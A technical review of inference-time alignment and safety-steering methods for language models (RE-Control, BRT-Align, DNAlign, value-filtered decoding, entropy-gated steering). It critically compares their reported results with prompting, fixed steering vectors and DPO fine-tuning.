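Entesari and colleagues left RE-Control out of their comparisons, citing its weaker results in earlier work and their limited computing resources, so the Fisher penalty has not been tested directly against RE-Control's small steps. The two could be combined, because the penalty needs only the token probabilities and the output matrix. The penalty would limit how far an out-of-date or inaccurate value function could move the text, but it would not make the function's gradient more accurate.

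MISVO took about twice as long as best-of-N for the same number of responses. It took 49 seconds per prompt compared with 24 on LFM2.5-1.2B, and 167 compared with 79 on Gemma3-4B. It also needed about three times the memory, with 10.7 GB compared with 3.7 GB on LFM2.5-1.2B, and 38.8 GB compared with 12.2 GB on Gemma3-4B.

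## Safety values and intervening only when needed

A KL penalty limits how far steering moves a model, but steering can still change every answer, including answers that didn't need changing. That suits a method that aims to raise the expected reward at every token. A safety method can instead aim only to keep the response out of a harmful region, and otherwise leave the hidden states unchanged.

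Maximising reward and avoiding harm can favour different tokens. Suppose that after token A, the response earns a reward of 9 in 95% of cases but turns harmful and earns 0 in the other 5%. After token B, it always earns 7. The expected rewards are 8.55 and 7, so RE-Control would push towards A. A safety method would push away from A if a 5% risk of harm is too high. If neither token could lead to harm, the safety method would not intervene, even if one token earned more.

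### A value for the worst moment

In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) borrow reachability analysis, which engineers use for aircraft and self-driving cars. It starts from a set of failure states, such as collisions, and works backwards to find every state that leads to one. These states form the backward reachable tube.

In their method, BRT-Align, the state $z_t$ is the hidden state of the latest token after layer 20 of the language model. An offensive-language classifier trained on about 58 million tweets defines failure. If $c$ is the probability it gives that the text so far is offensive, the safety margin is $\ell(z_t) = 0.5 - c$, and the text has failed if the margin is zero or less. Karnik and Bansal assume that the model always writes its most likely token, so each state has only one future. The safety value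 is the lowest margin along that future:

$$V(z_t) = \min_{\tau \ge t}\, \ell(z_\tau)$$

RE-Control's value function predicts only the final reward, so it can miss a bad passage in the middle of a response. Suppose the margins at five successive tokens are 0.4, 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. The safety value at each token is the lowest margin from that token onward, so the safety values are −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, which gives a warning at the first token. A function that predicts only the final margin would return 0.3 throughout.

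The training target looks one token ahead, as in RE-Control, but takes a minimum:

$$V(z_t) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z_t) + \gamma \min\big(\ell(z_t),\, V(z_{t+1})\big), \qquad \gamma = 0.99$$

Karnik and Bansal also trained a simpler version that uses the final margin as the target for every state, and used its weights to initialize the worst-case version.

### When BRT-Align steers

The control signal depends on a threshold $\alpha$ and a maximum length $R$:

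$$u_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } V(z_t) > \alpha \\ \arg\max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le R} V(z_t + \epsilon) & \text{if } V(z_t) \le \alpha \end{cases}$$

In the second case, the method draws random edits of length up to $R$ and uses the one with the highest value. The chosen thresholds ranged from 0 to 0.3. At 0.3, steering starts once the predicted worst probability of offence reaches 20%.

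Karnik and Bansal call the edits minimal, but the rule only limits when the method steers. When the method does steer, it picks the edit with the highest value, not the smallest edit that would be enough. For Qwen2-1.5B, they set $R$ to 100, although the longest layer-20 state they measured in that model had length 80. An edit could therefore be larger than the state it changed.

They tested the value functions as alarms on responses from Llama2-7b. For comparison, they retrained RE-Control's value function on the same classifier's scores and hidden states from the same layer.

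| Value function | Offensive responses flagged | Inoffensive responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Control | 0% | 0% |
| BRT-Align, final margin | 96% | 16% |
| BRT-Align, worst case | 98% | 25% |

Because most responses are inoffensive, these false-alarm rates would make many of the alarms false. Llama2-7b gave offensive responses to 14% of the test prompts in BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful requests. At the rates above, the worst-case version would flag 139 of the 141 offensive responses to 1,000 such prompts and 215 of the 859 inoffensive ones, so about three in five of its alarms would be false. The final-margin version would raise about as many false alarms as true ones.

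To test steering, Karnik and Bansal took prompts that had produced offensive responses and measured how often the steered response was inoffensive.

| Model | RE-Control | BRT-Align, final margin | BRT-Align, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 33.4% | 84.7% | 84.8% |
| Llama2-7b | 48.4% | 70.6% | 73.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 38.0% | 66.5% | 69.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 16.9% | 28.6% | 54.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.4% | 61.0% | 67.4% |

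BRT-Align clearly did better than RE-Control here, but the worst-case value explains little of the difference except on Falcon-7B. The final-margin version has the same target as RE-Control's value function, the score of the finished response, and still did far better than RE-Control on four of the five models. The two differ in that RE-Control bootstraps its targets and steers by gradient at every token. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered more.

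Results on all prompts, safe and unsafe, are less impressive. For Qwen2-1.5B, the share of inoffensive responses rose from 92.0% to 96.8% with the worst-case version. If steering had repaired 85% of the offensive responses and made none of the inoffensive ones offensive, the share would have reached about 98.8%. By the same calculation, each of the other models fell one to two percentage points short. The comparison is rough because the full-set figures come from a single training run, but it suggests that steering made some inoffensive responses offensive.

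Steering also made responses less relevant. On the prompts that had produced offensive responses, the worst-case version had a coherence score of 0.47 on Qwen2-1.5B and 0.42 on Ministral-8B, compared with 0.56 on both models for RE-Control. In one example, the unsteered model continues a sentence with a description of sexual violence, while the steered model generates a question about how the reader would feel in the shoes of "a 5000mm snowstorm".

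The classifier is also a narrow test of harm. On UltraSafety, a set of 3,000 harmful instructions, it rated 96% to 99.6% of the unsteered responses as safe, depending on the model. A response that politely explained how to do something dangerous would probably be rated safe. Karnik and Bansal say their experiments don't cover misinformation, encouragement of self-harm or jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training).

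### Does any guarantee survive?

If BRT-Align's value function were exact, any state with a positive value would lead to an inoffensive response without steering, so the method could safely leave it alone. If an edit raised a state's value above zero, the unsteered model could finish the response safely from there. Even with an exact value function, though, such an edit is not guaranteed to exist within the radius $R$.

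The guarantee no longer holds when the value function is learned, and Karnik and Bansal give no bound on the network's errors. The state, like RE-Control's input, also omits the stored keys and values, so it doesn't fully determine the tokens that follow. Even the full state wouldn't determine them if the model samples its tokens. The learned value is a prediction, and a positive value doesn't guarantee that a response is safe.

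### DNAlign: restricting the direction of the edit

*DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also aims to leave harmless answers alone, but it restricts the direction of the control signal instead of its timing. It steers at every token and removes any part of the signal that lies along directions typical of neutral prompts.

To find these directions, they ran 20,000 prompts from SHP through the model and collected the final-layer hidden states as the columns of a matrix. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, then gave the $k$ directions that account for most of these states. With these as the columns of $U$, the projection matrix is

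$$P = I - U U^\top$$

Multiplying a vector by $P$ removes its components along the $k$ neutral directions. At each token, DNAlign runs 100 steps of gradient ascent,

$$u \leftarrow u + \alpha\, \nabla_u V(s + P u),$$

with a step size of 0.2 in the main experiments, and then adds $Pu$ to the state. The value function is a three-layer network trained with RE-Control's bootstrapped loss.

For example, if the only neutral direction is $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the control signal is $(1, 2)$, the projection gives $(-0.6, 0.8)$, which is perpendicular to the neutral direction.

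The projected control signal is added to the hidden state, so it shifts the logits by $WPu$ whatever the state is. Dang and colleagues say that the signal can't alter the model's representation of neutral content, which would follow if the edit changed the model's weights instead. A weight change $\Delta$ multiplies the state, and $P$ maps any state that lies entirely in the neutral directions to zero, so $\Delta P$ has no effect on it.

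The earlier three-token example shows the difference. The neutral state $(0.8, 0.6)$ gives "Sure", "Sorry" and "Maybe" probabilities of 0.49, 0.41 and 0.10. Adding the projected signal $(-0.6, 0.8)$ changes them to 0.20, 0.67 and 0.13, so the model becomes much more likely to begin with "Sorry" on the kind of prompt that the projection should protect.

The measured rewards fit this argument. The reward model UltraRM-13B supplied the training rewards and also scored the results. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge model rated overall quality from 1 to 10.

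| Model and dataset | Reward: unsteered | RE-Control | DNAlign | Quality: unsteered | RE-Control | DNAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | 0.14 | 0.96 | 1.23 | 5.36 | 5.94 | 6.16 |
| Vicuna-7B, SHP | 0.39 | 0.75 | 1.08 | 6.33 | 6.50 | 6.97 |
| Qwen-7B, HH-RLHF | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 7.15 | 7.25 | 7.38 |
| Qwen-7B, SHP | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 6.66 | 6.69 | 6.90 |

DNAlign scored highest in every row. On SHP, it raised the reward by 0.68 for Vicuna-7B and 0.59 for Qwen-7B. SHP consists mostly of harmless questions and supplied the neutral prompts for the projection, so a method that left neutral answers unchanged would barely affect rewards on it. Qwen-7B gained less, 0.39, on HH-RLHF, which includes harmful prompts. DNAlign seems to be a fairly effective method for raising rewards in general.

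The evidence on safety is indirect because the tables give average rewards, which also depend on helpfulness, rather than the share of harmful responses. Dang and colleagues tested the method on harmful datasets it had not trained on, and rewards rose there too.

Dang and colleagues tested whether Qwen-7B kept its abilities on six harmless datasets, including Alpaca, Dolly and questions from Reddit's "Explain like I'm five" forum. Diversity and coherence stayed close to the unsteered model's, but the judge's quality score fell slightly below it on some datasets. They attribute this to strict safety filtering, yet the projection was meant to prevent that kind of loss. Their coherence score compares word frequencies with those of a reference answer, so it doesn't measure whether the facts are still right. They also varied the number of prompts used to build the projection, but running the same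 method without the projection would be a better test of what it contributes.

### Rejecting only unsafe tokens

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) filters tokens instead of editing hidden states. A small network uses the hidden state to estimate the probability that the finished response will be safe, which is called the value. The model draws candidate tokens from its usual probabilities, and the method keeps the first whose estimated value is at least $c$. If all $K$ candidates fail, it takes the one with the highest value. The method checks the value at every token but changes the text only when it rejects a candidate.

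Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 0.67 and a value of 0.40, "Sorry" has 0.24 and 0.95, and "Maybe" has 0.09 and 0.80. With $c = 0.5$, the filter removes "Sure", and the probabilities of "Sorry" and "Maybe" rise to 0.73 and 0.27. With $c = 0.3$, the filter changes nothing. Controlled Decoding's exponential weighting would change the probabilities in both cases.

Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on unnecessary interventions. Let $p$ be the probability that the unsteered model answers a given prompt safely. If the value is exact, the chance that it ever falls below $c$ during a safe response is at most

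$$\frac{c}{1-c} \cdot \frac{1-p}{p}$$

Once the value falls below $c$, the response has less than a $c$ chance of ending safely. Among responses whose value falls below $c$, the ratio of safe to unsafe ones is less than $c/(1-c)$. Unsafe responses make up only $1-p$ of all responses, so safe responses whose value falls below $c$ make up at most $c(1-p)/(1-c)$. Dividing by $p$ gives the bound. For a prompt that the model answers safely 90% of the time, a threshold of 0.5 disturbs at most 11% of safe responses, and a threshold of 0.2 at most 3%.

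A learned value function can break this bound too, but calibrating the threshold fixes this. Einbinder and colleagues collect safe responses from the unsteered model and record the lowest estimated value in each. They then set the threshold so that only the desired share of these responses falls below it. With 999 responses and a target of 5%, they would choose the highest threshold that triggers intervention on no more than 49 of them. The chance of intervening on a new safe response is then at most 5%, however inaccurate the value function is, provided the new prompts resemble the calibration prompts.

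This guarantee covers only false interventions. A value function that returned random numbers would also satisfy it, without making anything safer. In the experiments, the actual rate of false interventions closely followed the target.

One experiment shows that a large safety gain can have drawbacks. The same judge model that labelled the value function's training data also scored harmlessness.

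| Dataset | Target rate of false interventions | Harmless: unsteered | Controlled decoding | Value filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 45% | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85% | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% |
| BeaverTails | 65% | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% |

At these settings, the filter could alter about half or more of the responses that were already safe. Lower targets are possible but bring smaller safety gains. An altered response isn't necessarily worse, and the filter's responses stayed closer to the unsteered model's than those of the other decoding methods. When the original response was already safe, the filter didn't noticeably reduce helpfulness, but the other methods did.

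Einbinder and colleagues also added random noise to the value estimates. With noise twice as large as the estimate's normal variation within a response, the filter still scored 94.5%, 87.5% and 89.5%. They present this as robustness, but it is also unclear how much of the gain depended on accurate values.

### Steering only where the model is uncertain

Hu and colleagues save on value estimates as well as on changes to the text. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, measure the entropy of the next-token probabilities,

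$$E_t = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

which is zero when the model is certain and grows as it spreads its probability over more tokens. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, a value model scores the ten most likely tokens and reweights them by the exponential of their values. Otherwise the model writes its next token undisturbed.

The best entropy threshold was usually near 1.0. With natural logarithms, the method would steer when three tokens are equally likely (entropy 1.10) but not when their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 (entropy 0.83).

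In nearly all the models Hu and colleagues tested, the method worked best when it steered between 20% and 80% of tokens. Steering more tokens brought no further gain and sometimes lowered the reward, perhaps because errors in the value model also affected tokens the language model would have chosen well by itself. Choosing the same share of tokens at random worked less well, so the entropy test finds useful places to steer.

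Entropy measures uncertainty rather than danger. Harmful prompts led to higher entropy and therefore to more steering, but the method still intervenes regularly in harmless answers. It determines where guidance is most useful, but not whether a response needs any. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens can have large effects later on.

### A response that turns harmful late

A threshold is hardest to set for a response that looks harmless for a long time before turning harmful. Suppose BRT-Align's safety margin stays at 0.4 and then falls to −0.2. With the factor $\gamma = 0.99$, the training target $k$ tokens before the fall is $0.4 - 0.6 \times 0.99^k$. This target is below zero only in the last 40 tokens before the fall, so even a perfectly trained network with a threshold of 0 would give no earlier warning. Raising the threshold to 0.3 extends the warning to 178 tokens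 but also flags more harmless text.

In practice, warnings came much later than that. Karnik and Bansal report that the worst-case version flagged offensive text 7 to 10 tokens in advance on average. In one of their examples, the alarm came before the profane insult that ends an otherwise harmless story about a footballer in a restaurant.

When the model samples its tokens, an early warning may not be possible. If 2% of continuations turn harmful near the end, the correct probability of safety is 0.98 until that point, and no sensible threshold would stop a response with so high a value. Value-filtered decoding can still act in time because it checks each candidate before adding it to the text. But harm can also build up through many tokens that each lower the value only slightly. By the time every candidate falls below the threshold, the filter can only choose the least bad one. Unlike the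 backtracking algorithm VGB, it can't delete what the model has already written.

The value function must also detect when a response starts to go wrong. Hu and colleagues inserted a nonsense phrase at various points in finished responses and measured how far the predicted values at the phrase fell below those elsewhere. They tested a value model trained in the usual way, with the final reward as the target at every token. On one dataset, its predictions dropped by 5.2 standard deviations when the phrase came at the start of the response, but by only 1.3 when it came halfway through. Such models' predictions were nearly constant after the first few tokens.

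The remedy is to require only that the average prediction over a response match its reward. The drop half-way through then grew to 4.8 standard deviations, and steering worked better. But the new loss doesn't define a value function in the usual sense. For a three-token response with a reward of 3, predictions of 9, 0 and 0 fit as perfectly as 3, 3 and 3. A score for local quality would also do better on the nonsense test than a true value function, because the expected final reward should stay low after a bad phrase instead of recovering.

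The filter of Einbinder and colleagues may have the same weakness, since it also learns from one label per response. Its training loss penalises changes in the score between neighbouring tokens, which discourages the sudden drop needed when a response turns harmful late. The entropy test has a different weakness, because the method never uses the value model when the language model is confident about a harmful next word.

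### A harmless question that resembles a harmful one

The question "How do I kill a Python process?" is safe, but suppose the word "kill" makes the value function underestimate the probability of a safe response by 0.5. If the true probability is 0.97 after "Sure", 0.99 after "Sorry" and 0.98 after "Maybe", the estimates are 0.47, 0.49 and 0.48. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter rejects every candidate and falls back on the one with the highest estimate. If it draws eight candidates, the response begins with "Sorry" 89% of the time, compared with 24% for the unsteered model.

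An exponential reweighting with a strength of 2 would raise "Sorry" only from 24% to 25%, because the shared error cancels out, as it does in RE-Control's gradient. Einbinder and colleagues show that the filter tolerates errors well when the true values are far from the threshold. However, an error that depends on the prompt can push every candidate across the threshold at once. The filter is vulnerable to this because deciding whether to intervene requires the right absolute value, not just the right ranking.

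In one of BRT-Align's examples, a user asked gpt-oss-20b why one swearword suits a person better than another, and the model explained the difference in grammar. The classifier counted this answer as offensive, presumably because the answer had to repeat the words. The steered answer, which counts as a success in the results, told the user that profanity is inappropriate and can create a hostile environment.

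Calibrating the threshold doesn't prevent such cases, because the limit on false interventions is an average over all safe responses. If 5% of safe responses answer questions of this kind, a filter with a 5% target could intervene on all of them and still meet that target. Calibrating separately on sensitive but harmless questions would protect these responses. But if the value function can't distinguish these questions from harmful ones, the lower threshold would also let more harmful answers through.

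## Measured gains over prompting, fixed steering, guided decoding and fine-tuning

Value-guided editing needs a trained value function and access to the model's hidden states, so it is worth using only if it outperforms simpler methods. Kong and colleagues compared RE-Control with an instruction in the prompt, a fixed steering vector, two kinds of guided decoding, and light fine-tuning. Ashrafi and colleagues later repeated the fine-tuning comparison and got a different result.

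### RE-Control against other frozen-weight methods

Kong and colleagues tested Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B on HH-RLHF, and Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B on SHP. They limited answers to 128 tokens, or roughly 95 words. The reward model scored every answer, and GPT-4 compared a sample of them with the responses people preferred in the dataset. GPT-4 received each pair in random order and scored both responses from 1 to 10. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the model's answer got the higher score.

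GPT-4 judged responses to 300 prompts from HH-RLHF. The SHP evaluation probably also used 300 prompts, because all its win rates end in .0, .3 or .6, as counts out of 300 do when converted to percentages and truncated to one decimal place.

The table gives each win rate in percent, followed by the average reward in brackets. The two datasets have different reward models, so their rewards aren't comparable.

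| Method | Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | Falcon-7B, HH-RLHF | Vicuna-7B, SHP | Llama-3-8B, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 57.6 (5.89) | 42.3 (3.44) | 40.3 (−5.68) | 56.3 (−4.64) |
| Fixed vector | 64.3 (5.91) | 52.6 (3.45) | 49.3 (−5.65) | 57.0 (−4.49) |
| Prompting | 66.0 (5.91) | 52.3 (4.01) | 56.6 (−4.83) | 59.6 (−4.45) |
| Guided decoding, reward model | 72.3 (5.46) | – | 55.6 (−5.65) | – |
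| Guided decoding, value function | 74.6 (6.11) | 49.6 (4.40) | 41.0 (−5.62) | 64.0 (−4.41) |
| RE-Control | 75.6 (6.21) | 58.0 (3.51) | 58.0 (−5.38) | 71.0 (−4.39) |
| Guided decoding, value function, with prompting | 74.3 (6.12) | 51.6 (3.62) | 56.3 (−4.88) | 68.0 (−4.25) |
| RE-Control with prompting | 80.3 (6.27) | 62.6 (4.08) | 63.6 (−4.63) | 77.0 (−4.14) |

The prompting baseline tells the model that the assistant gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". One version of guided decoding uses the reward model and works only if the reward model and the language model share a tokenizer, so the table has no results for it on Falcon-7B and Llama-3-8B. The other version is the "CD prefix" baseline.

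RE-Control raised the win rate by 15 to 18 percentage points over the unsteered model. Diversity and coherence changed by at most about 0.01. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025), which introduces a rival steering method, reports a similar gain on HH-RLHF, from 66.7% without steering to 80.0% with RE-Control.

The gain over prompting was smaller and less consistent, from 1.4 points for Vicuna-7B on SHP to 11.4 for Llama-3-8B. In two of the four settings, the one-sentence instruction raised the reward by more than RE-Control did. But adding RE-Control to the instruction raised the win rate by another 7 to 17 points.

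Kong and colleagues report that RE-Control with prompting beat the strongest baseline by 7.6%, 19.0%, 12.4% and 13.2%. These gains are relative (80.3 is 7.6% more than 74.6), and the leads in percentage points are 5.7, 10.0, 7.0 and 9.0. On HH-RLHF, the strongest baseline had no added instruction, so part of the lead there may come from the prompt.

RE-Control's win rate was 5 to 14 points higher than the fixed vector's. In the first three settings, the fixed vector raised the reward by only 0.01 to 0.03 but the win rate by 7 to 10 points. On Llama-3-8B, it raised the reward the most, by 0.15, but the win rate barely changed. Three win-rate gains of that size are unlikely to be chance, so GPT-4's judgments probably reflected something that the reward model didn't measure.

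Ties may explain part of this. A tie doesn't count as a win, so a slight improvement that turns many ties into wins can raise the win rate sharply. When Kanai and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two methods' answers on these datasets, 6% to 50% of the comparisons were ties. But both answers came from the same language model, and ties with a response from the dataset are presumably rarer.

RE-Control raised the win rate by an average of 16.5 points, while a steering vector that hardly changed the reward raised it by 6.7. A control using random edits of similar strength would show how much of RE-Control's gain depends on the value function.

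### One value function, two uses

The paper's cleanest comparison is between the two methods that use RE-Control's value function, because they differ only in how they use its predictions.

With only 300 prompts, the win rates are fairly imprecise. If the true win rate is $p$ and there are $n$ prompts, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A win rate of 58% has a standard error of 2.8 points, so its 95% margin is about ±5.6 points. The difference between two win rates has a wider margin because both rates have sampling error. For Falcon-7B, the combined standard error is $\sqrt{2.9^2 + 2.8^2} = 4.1$ points, which gives a margin of ±8.0 points.

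| Setting | RE-Control's lead | 95% margin | Lead when both use prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | 1.0 | ±6.9 | 6.0 |
| Falcon-7B, HH-RLHF | 8.4 | ±8.0 | 11.0 |
| Vicuna-7B, SHP | 17.0 | ±7.9 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, SHP | 7.0 | ±7.5 | 9.0 |

The lead for Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF is three prompts out of 300. The lead for Falcon-7B is borderline, the lead for Llama-3-8B is within the margin of error, and only the lead for Vicuna-7B on SHP is clearly larger than sampling error. But the same method leads in all eight comparisons, and its average lead is 8.3 points both with and without prompting, with a margin of about ±4. These margins treat the two methods' results as independent. If GPT-4 judged both methods on the same prompts, a paired analysis would probably be more precise, but it would require the number of prompts on which their results differed.

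RE-Control therefore did better on average than this form of guided decoding, but the baseline was at a disadvantage. Kong and colleagues tuned RE-Control on validation prompts but left guided decoding at the default settings of an earlier codebase, with ten candidates and a weight of 1 on the value. With Vicuna-7B on SHP, where RE-Control had its largest lead, guided decoding raised the win rate only from 40.3% to 41.0% and the reward by 0.06. A fairer test would tune the weight on the same validation prompts, or compare the two methods at equal KL divergence.

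### Falcon-7B: a higher reward and a lower win rate

On Falcon-7B, guided decoding with the value function had an average reward of 4.40, compared with 3.51 for RE-Control. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap means people should prefer the guided-decoding answer 71% of the time. But when GPT-4 judged the answers, RE-Control had the higher win rate, at 58.0% compared with 49.6% for guided decoding.

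Over-optimisation is a likely explanation. Guided decoding lowered diversity from 0.705 to 0.648 and coherence from 0.613 to 0.575, so its answers were more repetitive and less closely related to the prompt. RE-Control left both measures almost unchanged. Judged by reward alone, guided decoding would have seemed much better.

The results with prompting suggest that the value function was also unreliable. Guided decoding raised Falcon-7B's reward by 0.96 without the instruction, but lowered it by 0.39, from 4.01 to 3.62, when the instruction was added. The value function had learned from answers to prompts without the instruction, so its ranking of tokens may not have carried over to prompts with it. RE-Control raised the reward by 0.07 in both cases. Its edits were small, so they gained little when the value function's predictions were useful and did no harm when the predictions were poor.

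However, a reward gain of 0.07 would raise the chance that people prefer the steered answer to the unsteered one only from 50% to 52%. RE-Control's win rate on Falcon-7B rose by 15.7 points. As with the fixed vector, most of the improvement that GPT-4 detected was not an increase in the reward, which the method was built to raise.

### Fine-tuning in the original comparison

Kong and colleagues also fine-tuned Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF with PPO and DPO. They used low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original weights fixed and learn a small correction to some of the weight matrices. A rank-8 correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix is the product of a 4,096 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 4,096 matrix, so it has 65,536 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

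| Method | Reward | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 5.894 | 0.816 | 0.568 |
| DPO | 6.048 | 0.807 | 0.567 |
| PPO | 6.089 | 0.815 | 0.559 |
| RE-Control | 6.214 | 0.824 | 0.579 |

RE-Control scored highest on all three measures. It led PPO by 0.125, which corresponds to people preferring its answers about 53% of the time. Kong and colleagues conclude that it is a competitive alternative to fine-tuning with adapters, but still recommend fine-tuning for users who need answers in real time.

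The adapters used rank 8. If they were applied to two matrices in each of Vicuna-7B's 32 layers, they would have 4.2 million trainable weights, about an eighth as many as RE-Control's value function. PPO would usually reach a higher reward with a weaker divergence penalty, so a single reward figure is not enough to judge what fine-tuning can achieve.

Comparing methods by reward also puts DPO at a disadvantage, because DPO training doesn't use the reward model's score. A DPO model could therefore rank last in this table even if people preferred its answers.

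### DPO against RE-Control and Pref-CTRL

Pref-CTRL adds a margin loss and a regulariser to RE-Control's training. Ashrafi and colleagues tested it on Vicuna-7B and Hermes-3-8B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, using 1,000 prompts from each dataset. Three judge models compared the answers, which were limited to 256 tokens, with the dataset's preferred responses. Each cell below gives the win rates according to Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and GPT-5.1, in that order.

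| Method | Vicuna-7B, SHP | Hermes-3-8B, SHP | Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | Hermes-3-8B, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.8 / 70.7 / 56.3 | 83.5 / 79.1 / 65.8 | 85.1 / 89.0 / 81.2 | 86.8 / 78.7 / 75.8 |
| RE-Control | 66.8 / 66.7 / 53.5 | 79.8 / 74.8 / 60.9 | 81.9 / 85.4 / 73.3 | 85.5 / 84.0 / 73.1 |
| Margin loss only | 72.2 / 67.6 / 50.2 | 80.0 / 77.5 / 59.9 | 80.7 / 82.5 / 72.4 | 86.7 / 83.7 / 73.2 |
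| Regulariser only | 68.1 / 64.6 / 51.7 | – | – | – |
| Pref-CTRL (both) | 73.5 / 70.0 / 53.7 | 80.4 / 76.4 / 61.4 | 82.9 / 85.6 / 74.6 | 85.7 / 84.3 / 73.6 |

The average rewards come from UltraRM-13B, which also supplied the training rewards for the value functions.

| Method | Vicuna-7B, SHP | Hermes-3-8B, SHP | Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | Hermes-3-8B, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −2.342 | −2.153 | −5.591 | −4.297 |
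| RE-Control | −2.652 | −2.303 | −5.408 | −4.321 |
| Margin loss only | −2.612 | −2.377 | −5.358 | −4.301 |
| Regulariser only | −2.884 | – | – | – |
| Pref-CTRL (both) | −2.454 | −2.166 | −5.288 | −4.268 |

DPO had a higher win rate than RE-Control in eleven of the twelve comparisons, and a higher one than Pref-CTRL in ten. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, it won in all four settings, by 2.7 to 7.9 points over RE-Control and 2.2 to 6.6 over Pref-CTRL. The exceptions came from the other two judges. With Llama-3.3, Pref-CTRL was ahead of DPO for Vicuna-7B on SHP, and with the DeepSeek model, both steering methods were more than five points ahead for Hermes-3-8B on HH-RLHF. With 1,000 prompts, the margin of error on a difference is about ±4 points, so many of the individual differences are inconclusive, but overall they favour DPO.

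Both papers tested one setting, Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF. RE-Control earned a higher reward than DPO by 0.17 in Kong and colleagues' experiment and by 0.18 in Ashrafi and colleagues', although the reward models were different. But in Ashrafi and colleagues' experiment, DPO scored higher with all three judges, including by 7.9 points with GPT-5.1. The original conclusion that RE-Control matches or beats fine-tuning therefore depends on using reward as the measure.

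DPO may also have been stronger in the second experiment. Both DPO runs used the same adapter rank, batch size, number of training steps and penalty strength, but Ashrafi and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high. Since one setting might matter this much, a single low-compute DPO run is a weak baseline for fine-tuning in general. Full fine-tuning, larger adapters or reinforcement learning with a well-tuned penalty could widen the gap.

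The results also don't include an unsteered model, so it is unclear how much of DPO's improvement the steering methods achieved. If the unsteered Vicuna-7B had a win rate of 60% on HH-RLHF with GPT-5.1 as the judge, RE-Control would have achieved 63% of DPO's gain. If the unsteered win rate were 70%, RE-Control would have achieved only 29%. The main practical argument for steering is then that it leaves the weights unchanged and can be switched off, not that its answers are better.

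### The gain from preference training

Pref-CTRL beat RE-Control in all twelve comparisons, but the average lead was only 1.4 points. Most of that lead came from Vicuna-7B on SHP, and without that setting the average is 0.7 points. The three judges rated the same answers, so the twelve comparisons come from four experiments and aren't independent.

Ashrafi and colleagues mark eleven of the twelve leads as statistically significant, based on a bootstrap test, which repeats the comparison on prompts drawn at random from the test set. Three of these leads are only 0.2 points, or two wins in 1,000. Even if the two methods differed on only those two prompts, about 14% of the random draws would include neither prompt and show no lead. These three leads therefore can't be significant at the 5% level in a test on win rates. The test may have used the judges' 1-to-10 scores instead, which contain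 more information.

The ablations suggest that the two added losses work well only together. With the margin loss alone, the win rate was below RE-Control's in six of twelve comparisons, including all three for Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF. The regulariser alone was tested only with Vicuna-7B on SHP, where it lowered the reward from −2.652 to −2.884 and had a higher win rate than RE-Control according to only one of the three judges.

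RE-Control may also have had unsuitable settings in this comparison. Ashrafi and colleagues gave both methods the same step size and 100 updates per token. For Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF, the step size times the number of updates was 50, compared with 15 in the original experiments. Each method would need to be tuned separately to rule this out as the cause of a one-point lead.

### Stronger forms of fixed steering

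RE-Control derived its fixed steering vector by predicting the reward before the answer began, so the vector largely reflects which prompts are easy and is a weak example of fixed steering.

Ashrafi and colleagues included a stronger steering baseline, conditional activation steering, which uses the model's activations on the input to decide whether to steer. For Hermes-3-8B on HH-RLHF, its win rates with the three judges were 86.0%, 79.9% and 74.7%, compared with 85.5%, 84.0% and 73.1% for RE-Control. Pref-CTRL was within half a point of RE-Control. Conditional steering was slightly better than RE-Control with two judges and about four points worse with the third. In this one setting, computing a new direction at every token brought no clear advantage.

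*Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) learns edits from preference pairs, without a reward model or value function. It first switches off components of the model, such as attention heads, one at a time to measure how much each helps or hinders the preferred behaviour. It then trains either a constant vector or a small linear function of the current state at a few of the most relevant components. The loss has the same form as DPO's, but training updates only these edits.

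The edits have between 256 and 16,384 trainable parameters, at least 2,000 times fewer than RE-Control's three-layer value function. Zhang and colleagues report "DPO-competitive operating points" on three tasks: answering from a supplied text that contradicts what the model has learned, writing film reviews with a given sentiment, and summarising Reddit posts. The edits could also improve models already trained with DPO, so steering and fine-tuning can be combined. The DPO models were existing checkpoints trained with different data and computation from the edits, so the results don't show which method makes better use of the same data. They do suggest that simple learned edits can be effective when they are trained using measurements of their effects, and that a context-dependent gradient adds less than RE-Control's lead over its own fixed vector implies.

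### Limits of the metrics

Average reward is the least informative measure because it comes from the same reward model that was used to train the value function and help choose the settings. Win rates from a separate judge avoid this problem but have other weaknesses.

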